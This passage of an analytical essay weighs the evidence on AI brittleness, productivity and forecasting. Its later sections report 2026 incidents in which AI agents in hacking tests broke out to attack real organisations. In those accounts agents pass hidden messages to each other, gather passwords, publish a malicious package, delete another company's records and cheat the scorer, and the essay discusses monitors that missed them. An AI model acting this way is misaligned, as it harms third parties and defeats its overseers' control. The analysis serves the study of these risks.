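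A model can also fail because it lacks an ability, which is a different problem from brittleness. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) asked recent models questions about space and physics based on images. Several did little better than a rule that always gives the same answer. Adding visual grain to the images made almost no difference (the largest loss was 6.1 points, for Claude Opus 5), so the models' trouble was mostly with reasoning rather than seeing the picture. AI proved famous conjectures in the same year, which makes this a good example of jaggedness, which means being very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

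### Puzzles of rising size

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A researcher can therefore make the task longer by adding disks, without changing the rules.

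In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test the reasoning models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to write out a complete list of moves, and a simulator checked every move. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles but clearly better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi, all the models failed almost every time. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, even though they were far from their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt did not help.

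Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. One of the other puzzles involves getting pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted the models' answers to those cases as failures. Lawsen was right, and the team dropped them. They pointed out, however, that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then found that models could solve solvable versions with more than 100 pairs. Those versions are simple despite their size, because with a boat for four, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until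 everyone is across.

Lawsen's other main objection is that the models ran out of space. Each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 disks but not 13. This can't explain failures at eight disks, where a full solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stopped early because the answer was getting long. Some did write this in their output. But according to the Apple team, the first mistake with eight disks typically came at around move 40, and stopping early to save space wouldn't explain an illegal move.

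A more interesting possibility is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then its chance of completing $T$ moves is

$$P(\text{all correct})=p^T$$

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves the 31-move puzzle 73% of the time, the 255-move puzzle 8% of the time and the 1,023-move puzzle almost never. So a sharp collapse doesn't have to mean that reasoning breaks down at some level of difficulty. But a constant error rate doesn't fully fit the Apple results. At a constant rate, a model that has made a mistake by move 40 in half its attempts should solve the 31-move puzzle only about 60% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. The models apparently made more errors per move when the stack was taller.

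Both of these problems have remedies. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses no such program. It splits the puzzle into single moves, gives each move to separate copies of a language model and settles disagreements by a vote. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

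The Apple team object that a model's performance with tools is no evidence about its own reasoning, which is fair if the question is how a language model works. But a test of what an AI system could do in the world should let it use tools and check its work, because agents in use can do both. The "collapse" was a limit on what one model could write in one go, and systems built from such models have not turned out to share it. The system with 20 disks was still following a known procedure, so its success is little evidence of how well such systems plan when nobody has a procedure.

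### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a system can be far better than any human on average and still have a disastrous weakness. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, by training a second program solely to beat it. The attacker could run copies of KataGo to see how it would respond to any position, but could not look at its internal settings. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

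The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect until too late. More search time helped only partly. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, a setting at which it plays far better than the best humans. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

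KataGo's developer then trained it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker beat one patched version in 65% of games, and that another attacker beat a later version in 56%, even though that version searched much more deeply. An earlier KataGo with the same search as the first of those versions had lost about 96% of its games, so the patches helped, but they did not remove the weakness. Both studies are now old, and a newer program might do better. They showed that a program can beat every human champion and still lose to a strategy that a decent amateur would see through, a weakness that its results in ordinary games would not have revealed.

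### Guessing when the answer is unknown

For a weakness of current models, the clearest figures concern how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate":

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{questions answered wrongly}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}$$

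The rate's denominator includes the questions that the model declined as well as those it got wrong. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. When Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise mostly declined to answer, so the figure is not the share of all its answers that were false.

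Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten, so its rate is 60%. Another answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the remaining 60, so its rate is 10%. Both have given six false answers. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't have the correct answer. To find out how often it misleads people, you also need to know how many questions it can answer correctly.

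Other leading models behave very differently. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So language models don't have to guess often, and a critic who cites only Astra's figure is cherry-picking. But companies don't automatically fix the problem as their models improve, since Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in the world overall.

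### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure adaptability directly. François Chollet created the first version in 2019, while working at Google, to reward learning something new over knowing a lot. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but for years language models scored close to zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached about 76%, or 88% with much more computing power.

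A second version with harder rules came out in March 2025. Leading models' scores fell back to single figures, but the best models passed 50% before the end of the year. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment, and loses marks for using more actions than people need. At its release, people could complete all the games, while the leading models scored below 1%.

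Sceptics can point out that each new version of the benchmark has shown how much of the previous score came from preparation for a particular kind of puzzle. Concerned forecasters can reply that the first version stayed difficult for AI models for five years and the second for less than one. Both are correct, and a score from the week of a benchmark's release is a poor guide to how well models released six months later will do.

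Commercial video games are another test, because they take many hours and nobody designed them for AI. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player explores a world and trains creatures to fight, in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished a related game, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours, close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. Planned Obsolescence counts these runs as meeting a standard it set in January, which allowed no special training for the game and only a generic scaffold, the software that lets a model see the screen, press buttons and keep notes.

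This is good evidence of adaptability over long tasks. The improvement from months to 50 hours is large, even though the two games are not identical. It is weaker evidence that models can master something new, because Pokémon is decades old and the internet is full of guides to it. A model therefore starts with far more knowledge than a child who has never played.

With that problem in mind, the blog's author had set the harder standard of playing the card game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice. The author chose the game partly because less had been written about it to memorise. By August no AI system had come close. One project's agents won six of ten games at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one, even with software built specially for the series, which the standard does not allow. According to the same post, no AI had organised a wedding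 for 100 guests from start to finish, a job that calls for steady judgement over months.

### What the Riemann proof shows

The most impressive achievement on the other side is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson's (2026) version for beginners, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is that the number of primes up to $n$ is very close to what you would get if each whole number $x$ had an independent chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, with an error never much larger than $\sqrt{n}$.

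Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that the checkers had to confirm that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, that the code runs and proves that statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean. The proof passed. It has no readable version yet, and the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people understanding. That is a serious point about the purpose of mathematics, but it has little bearing on danger, since a system that could break into a power grid would be no safer if nobody understood how it did it.

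Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the method will generalise. He argues that it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years translating into Lean. He says biology and business have nothing comparable. He likens the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which was achieved by brute force and led to little else.

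Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which alarms him because that includes making AI better at making AI. He also notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI just solved a problem that happened to suit it. Forecasters had not expected a proof until about 2035.

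The evidence on human guidance is mixed. Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Anthropic reports that when someone had earlier asked Claude to prove the hypothesis outright, it failed, although it found a new partial result. These accounts support Marcus, but most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. The need for guidance may also be temporary. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

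Marcus's point about checking is stronger. Aaronson points out that, at the time of the announcement, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but mathematicians had retracted several without one. Evidently the systems still produce convincing errors, and an automatic checker catches them. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software, and a related version finished Pokémon.

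Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems, since both think that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Marcus stresses that much of what people do, such as negotiating a contract, can't be checked this way, while Yudkowsky stresses that some of the most dangerous abilities can. Hacking is a clear example, because an intruder either gets in or doesn't, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents were already good at it. AI research is a less clear case, because a program can measure whether a new training method raises a score, but a higher score may come from exploiting a flaw in the test.

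So failures at open-ended work would not refute Yudkowsky, and further proofs in Lean would not refute Marcus. To test between their views, researchers would need tasks that are easy to check but have no equivalent of mathlib, such as designing a faster chip or training a better model on a fixed budget. They should keep the final tests hidden, so that a system can't game them, and record every hint from an expert. If general models made large advances on several such tasks with little guidance, Yudkowsky's view would gain a lot of support. If progress stayed slow wherever people had not first built a large formal library, or stopped without expert help, Marcus would look right. A big advance in a field where checking is slow, such as finding drugs that succeed in clinical trials, would go beyond what either claims and would count heavily against Marcus.

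### From brittleness to safety

Even if AI systems remain brittle, that alone does not show that they are safe. The argument from brittleness to safety is strongest for a deliberate seizure of power, which would presumably require a long plan carried out against opponents who are looking for weaknesses. A system with a blind spot like KataGo's might well lose to much weaker opponents once they found it, and a system that errs in 1% of its steps will rarely complete hundreds of them without a mistake.

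But not every mistake is fatal. The Tower of Hanoi system reached a million steps by catching errors as they occurred, and in some tasks a single success is enough. If an attempt to break into a network works only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

An unreliable hacker can still be dangerous if failed attempts take little time or money and don't alert the defenders. A person who uses AI to cause harm can also check its work and throw away the bad answers.

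Brittleness increases the risk of accidents. A system that calculates confidently from an impossible premise, or invents missing facts, is a hazard in a hospital or a military command centre whether or not it has goals of its own. Brittleness is also a hazard in AI systems that companies use to monitor other AI systems. If a monitor has a blind spot like KataGo's, a much less capable agent might find it.

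Good behaviour can be brittle too. One reason given for expecting AI to stay under control is that today's models understand moral reasons and usually refuse harmful requests. But if small changes to a problem can make a model get its arithmetic wrong, small changes to a situation might make it behave badly. All four models Golsefid tested lost accuracy when the prompt contained strong enough instructions to do something else, although o4-mini's loss was substantial only at the most extreme level. A sceptic who says that these systems merely imitate patterns in their training data has little reason to trust them to behave well in circumstances unlike those in training.

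Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that organisations won't give important work to systems that keep making mistakes. That should protect against failures that show up early and often, like frequent guessing, but it offers less protection against rare ones. KataGo had beaten strong players for years before anyone found the ring-of-stones weakness, and a company that judged it by its results would have had good reason to trust it.

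## What systems in use have shown

Sceptics claim that AI changes the economy slowly when people put it to work, and that people stay in control of it. The evidence on the first claim is mixed. The evidence on the second is worse for the sceptics, because in the summer of 2026 four leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

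Programming is a difficult test for the view that AI will bring slow change, because programmers adopted AI early and a computer can check much of what they produce. Even so, METR found in 2025 that AI had slowed some programmers down.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. Because the draw was made separately for each task, differences in skill between developers are unlikely to explain the result.

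The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been trivial, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. Many claims about AI's usefulness at work rely on users' own reports.

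The trial is a poor guide to programming in general. The developers already knew their projects very well, which probably left less for an assistant to add, and the tools are now well over a year old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that, across more than 800 tasks, AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' by 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero.

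METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would require them to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too.

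In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, it will measure no saving. METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data provide very little evidence of how much more.

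A survey can study AI's effects without making anyone give it up, but it relies on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was much smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR asked the question. Speed and value can differ because AI encourages people to take on tasks that are quick but unimportant. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken a long time by hand but wasn't much needed.

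Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but recollections of this kind have often been inaccurate.

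The problem that spoiled METR's second trial may be more informative about the diffusion argument than the trial's results. Within about a year of finding that the tools slowed experts down, METR was struggling to find experts who would work without them. That is very fast adoption, at least in one occupation.

### From adoption to economic growth

Even in programming, AI can be in wide use without doing most of the work. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 4% of the commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. The figure excludes other AI tools, so AI's total share was higher.

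Users value the tools. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and some respondents named sums larger than their estimated salaries. It also notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments.

The effect on a whole economy depends on how many people use AI and how much more they get done. In a hypothetical economy where 15% of workers use AI daily, and those workers have average output, a 10% gain in their productivity would raise national output per hour by only 1.5%. That would be hard to distinguish from growth with other causes. If the same workers tripled their useful output, as the median answer about speed in METR's survey might suggest, national output per hour would rise by 30%, which would be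 obvious.

AI companies' revenue is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Customers evidently want what it sells, but revenue measures what they spend, including on experiments that may never pay off. And $20 billion is less than a thousandth of what the American economy produces in a year, so revenue can triple for a few years without much effect on national productivity. It can't do so indefinitely, because three more years of tripling would bring it to $540 billion, and by then customers would either have made large gains or have good reason to stop paying.

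OpenAI's revenue and programmers' habits show that AI can spread fast where it suits the work, but not that it is quickly changing the whole economy. Even economy-wide figures would reveal little about the AI companies themselves, where the incidents of 2026 began.

### Break-ins during tests

All of these incidents happened while developers or their partners were testing how well a model could hack. In such a test the model attacks a practice target, usually without some of the public version's safeguards, so that the developer can see the most harm it could do. The models were supposed to stay inside the test, but they reached the real internet and attacked real organisations.

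The break-in at Hugging Face in July involved the most agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to work separately found a way to leave each other messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might help the group. Others refused to take part, and one called what it saw "clearly unethical". Tasks that looked impossible were a large factor in the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

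Much of the effort did not even serve the agents' own goals. Many had obtained the right answer days earlier by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and blames both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

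OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records.

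Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have believed its targets were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission to attack. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, so researchers reran it from various points in the record with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and that they were reckless about causing harm. It found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

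Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account. Google disclosed a case on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' protected systems in May, during tests built around a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real internet address. Google said that Gemini stopped when it determined that the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that the behaviour was not misalignment.

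Google's verdict is close to Anthropic's first one, which did not hold up on closer examination. Google may still be right, and stopping is better than what Mythos 5 did. But an internal Anthropic model also stopped when it identified its target as real, and when researchers reran that case from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. A single run that ends well is therefore weak evidence that a model will reliably behave well.

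### Misalignment or negligence

People who work on AI safety have largely treated the incidents as failures of alignment. Some of the agents' written reasoning supports this view. One OpenAI agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks where it could earn a good score by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, it did nothing as bad. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, although another language model simulated the whole environment, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating was the only cause of the real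 incidents.

The OpenAI agents that gathered passwords for the group also did roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since access is useful for many purposes. In Thorstad's terms, this supports the claim that some agents pursue power, but not the claim that they would pursue it until humanity had no power left.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) rejects the word "rogue". It argues that a truly general intelligence would question its instructions when a plan became absurd, whereas language models only extend the story they have been given. On this view, the incidents show the limits of AI's generality. This is a fairly good description of the agents that spent days attacking Hugging Face for nothing, but a worse one of those that saw the same messages and refused. A system that can hack but can't tell when to stop is dangerous whether or not its intelligence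 is truly general.

Many security specialists think the companies were simply careless. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the lessons are about containment, and that 30-year-old principles still determine the outcome. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes that OpenAI had told its model to attempt advanced attacks, and cites experts who thought the model might never have escaped without a flaw in the test environment. Anthropic partly agrees. It admits it relied largely on a single layer of defence, and believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

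Negligence explains the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google better than the one at OpenAI, where the agents used previously unknown flaws, although OpenAI could have switched on its monitors. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by September Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, and that it then disclosed one. A forecast of how well safeguards will hold has to take into account how careful the labs have been.

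The two explanations are compatible, because each break-in needed both a model that would attack and a way out of the test. But they lead to different forecasts. If carelessness was the main problem, incidents should become rarer as companies adopt ordinary precautions, even while models improve. If alignment was the main problem, the same precautions will protect less well as models become more capable.

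There is only a little evidence so far to choose between these. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but 30% is still alarming. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would do in a real case.

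### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between these two camps in their September 2026 essay. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they don't think those methods will be enough in the future. They consider controlling increasingly capable agents an unsolved research problem, and think companies will manage it only if they invest in it.

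They would put additional money into control rather than alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, so that someone uses the tools that researchers develop. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself, and prefer to identify particular dangers and build defences against each, starting with hacking, which agents can do on their own. This approach is sensible, but it works only for dangers that someone has identified in time, and Anthropic says that its pre-release tests did not anticipate these incidents.

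They say three of their original expectations were wrong. First, they gave too little attention to risks during development and testing, when customers' caution can't yet protect anyone.

The second error was to trust companies to take basic precautions. Firms need to sell reliable products, but this gives them much less reason to be careful in internal tests, because the failures may never reach a buyer. The developers were also under pressure to produce new models quickly. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and that when it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, it found problems in more than 10% of them.

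Their third error was to underplay how uneven AI's abilities are, which is why they failed to see how quickly AI could improve at hacking. A forecast can be right about AI's average ability, or about its effect on the whole economy, and still miss the one skill that causes trouble.

They say that other distinctive claims have held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis, which holds that bad behaviour comes to light before agents can do serious harm. They add that these agents were bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern continues, people will have time to learn from small failures before facing large ones.

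### Whether the warning signs were visible

The harm was small compared with what warnings about AI describe. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data and the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. The agents were also far from stealthy. In early July, before the break-in, they made so many requests that they knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services.

OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing. Its first useful alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by then Hugging Face had announced a security breach. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. After an outage, security staff rebuilt the affected service and wiped the messages, but the people in charge did not realise what the messages were, and the tests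 resumed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of the events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the signs that staff had missed in May.

The other companies took longer, and for months nobody examined the evidence in their records. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the May break-ins at the end of July and judged that it did not have to disclose them publicly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not detect its first three cases until it carried out a review. The first search missed a fourth case, which took place in January and came to light in August.

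Selection is also a problem. The public hears only about incidents that someone discovers, so the known cases will always seem discoverable. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million records offers some reassurance, since it found nothing else as serious. However, the company also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. As far as anyone can tell, Mythos 5 was not trying to hide anything.

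If the concerned forecasters were right, small, early incidents would look much like these incidents. A moderately capable agent with bad aims or poor judgement would try things that it could neither finish nor hide, people would catch it, and the developer would fix the faults it could find. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the safety community as expecting alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. On that view, the real trouble would come later, and clumsy failures in 2026 would be unsurprising.

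Both sides can expect small failures first, so such failures should not change anyone's estimate very much. Suppose you put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and you think an incident like this was 90% likely by now if the danger is real and 60% likely if it isn't. Bayes' rule then raises your estimate to about 7%. But a sceptic who had trusted companies to take basic precautions might have given such an incident only a 10% chance in a safe world, and should move from 5% to 32%. The two failed expectations about testing and precautions therefore matter more to the argument than the small amount of damage.

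The continuity hypothesis also depends on what people do with a warning. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the United States "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before setting federal standards for such tests. OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, while Anthropic paused its hacking tests until it had better monitoring. These responses count in favour of Kapoor and Narayanan, although OpenAI was responding to the break-in, not to the signs in May.

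If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, they could make later warnings harder to see, because the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving just as badly. Anthropic tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning for this reason, but found that it had done so with some models by accident.

Later incidents could show more clearly than these did which view is right. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, damage should grow gradually, companies should discover break-ins sooner, and faults that developers fix should stay fixed. If the concerned forecasters are right, break-ins should take longer to discover as models improve, and some agents should start to hide what they are doing. Several of the 2026 cases went unnoticed for months, but investigators at Anthropic found no deliberate concealment in the cases they examined.

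## How a forecast is scored and what makes a record fair

Nobody can yet score Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that the damage from AI break-ins will grow gradually, because it has no date and does not define "gradually". Adding a date, a threshold and a named source for judging the outcome always changes a claim, and sometimes the new question has little to do with the original dispute.

### Turning a claim into a question

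To score the claim that AI may escape human control, a forecaster could turn it into a specific question, such as whether METR will report by 31 December 2030 that an AI system copied itself to an outside computer and avoided shutdown in at least half of its attempts. The threshold of half is invented, but the rest resembles the METR question from the 2023 study. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* counts that question among the strongest cruxes due to be resolved by 2030, because theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics but real demonstrations would.

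The claim was about what AI will do in the world, but the question is about what it can do in a test. A "yes" would not show that any system will try to escape, and a "no" might only mean that nobody ran the test. "Copied itself" is also vague, since it could mean starting a second copy on a rented server or breaking into a guarded data centre. Even the break-in at Hugging Face would not settle the question, because those agents were not trying to copy themselves.

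Sceptics often claim that AI will change the economy only slowly. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager on this, with the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners against the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person, as reported by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Measuring from the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Another clause covers the possibility that official statistics will someday include AI systems in the population.

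These terms are precise, but Moll could win under very different outcomes. If output per person grew by 10% a year until 2033, it would nearly double, and he would still win. He would probably also win if an AI-designed epidemic wrecked the economy in 2030, so the result will be weak evidence about danger.

The bet also tells us less about each side's forecast than a stated probability would. MacAskill stakes $60,000 against Moll's $240,000, so his side is worth taking for anyone who thinks the probability of fast growth is above 20%, and Moll's for anyone who thinks it is lower. A sceptic who puts the probability at 19% could accept the same terms as one who puts it at 0.1%.

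Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that can be answered quickly and clearly often have a doubtful connection to catastrophe, while the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. They suggest using groups of early indicators, each connected to the long-run outcome in a different way.

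In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) instead ask a less rigorous question: whether historians will agree by 2060 that humanity faced more than a one-in-three chance, between 2025 and 2055, of a catastrophe killing over 95% of the people alive in 2025. They put the probability of this agreement at 80%. Their question stays close to the danger claim and can resolve "yes" even if everyone survives, but the answer will be historians' opinion and is 34 years away.

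People also disagree about which indicators are relevant. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. That person could make the same benchmark forecasts as someone who expects human-level AI soon, and the results would not settle their disagreement.

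### The two scoring rules

Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The two usual scores are

$$\text{Brier score}=(p-o)^2\qquad\qquad\text{log score}=-\ln(p)$$

If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the log score is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. For both the Brier score and the log score, lower is better and a perfect forecast scores 0. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

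Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, report that superforecasters average a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, a test that compares people's forecasts with those of AI models. A person would get about the same score by saying 71% for every event that happened and 29% for every event that didn't.

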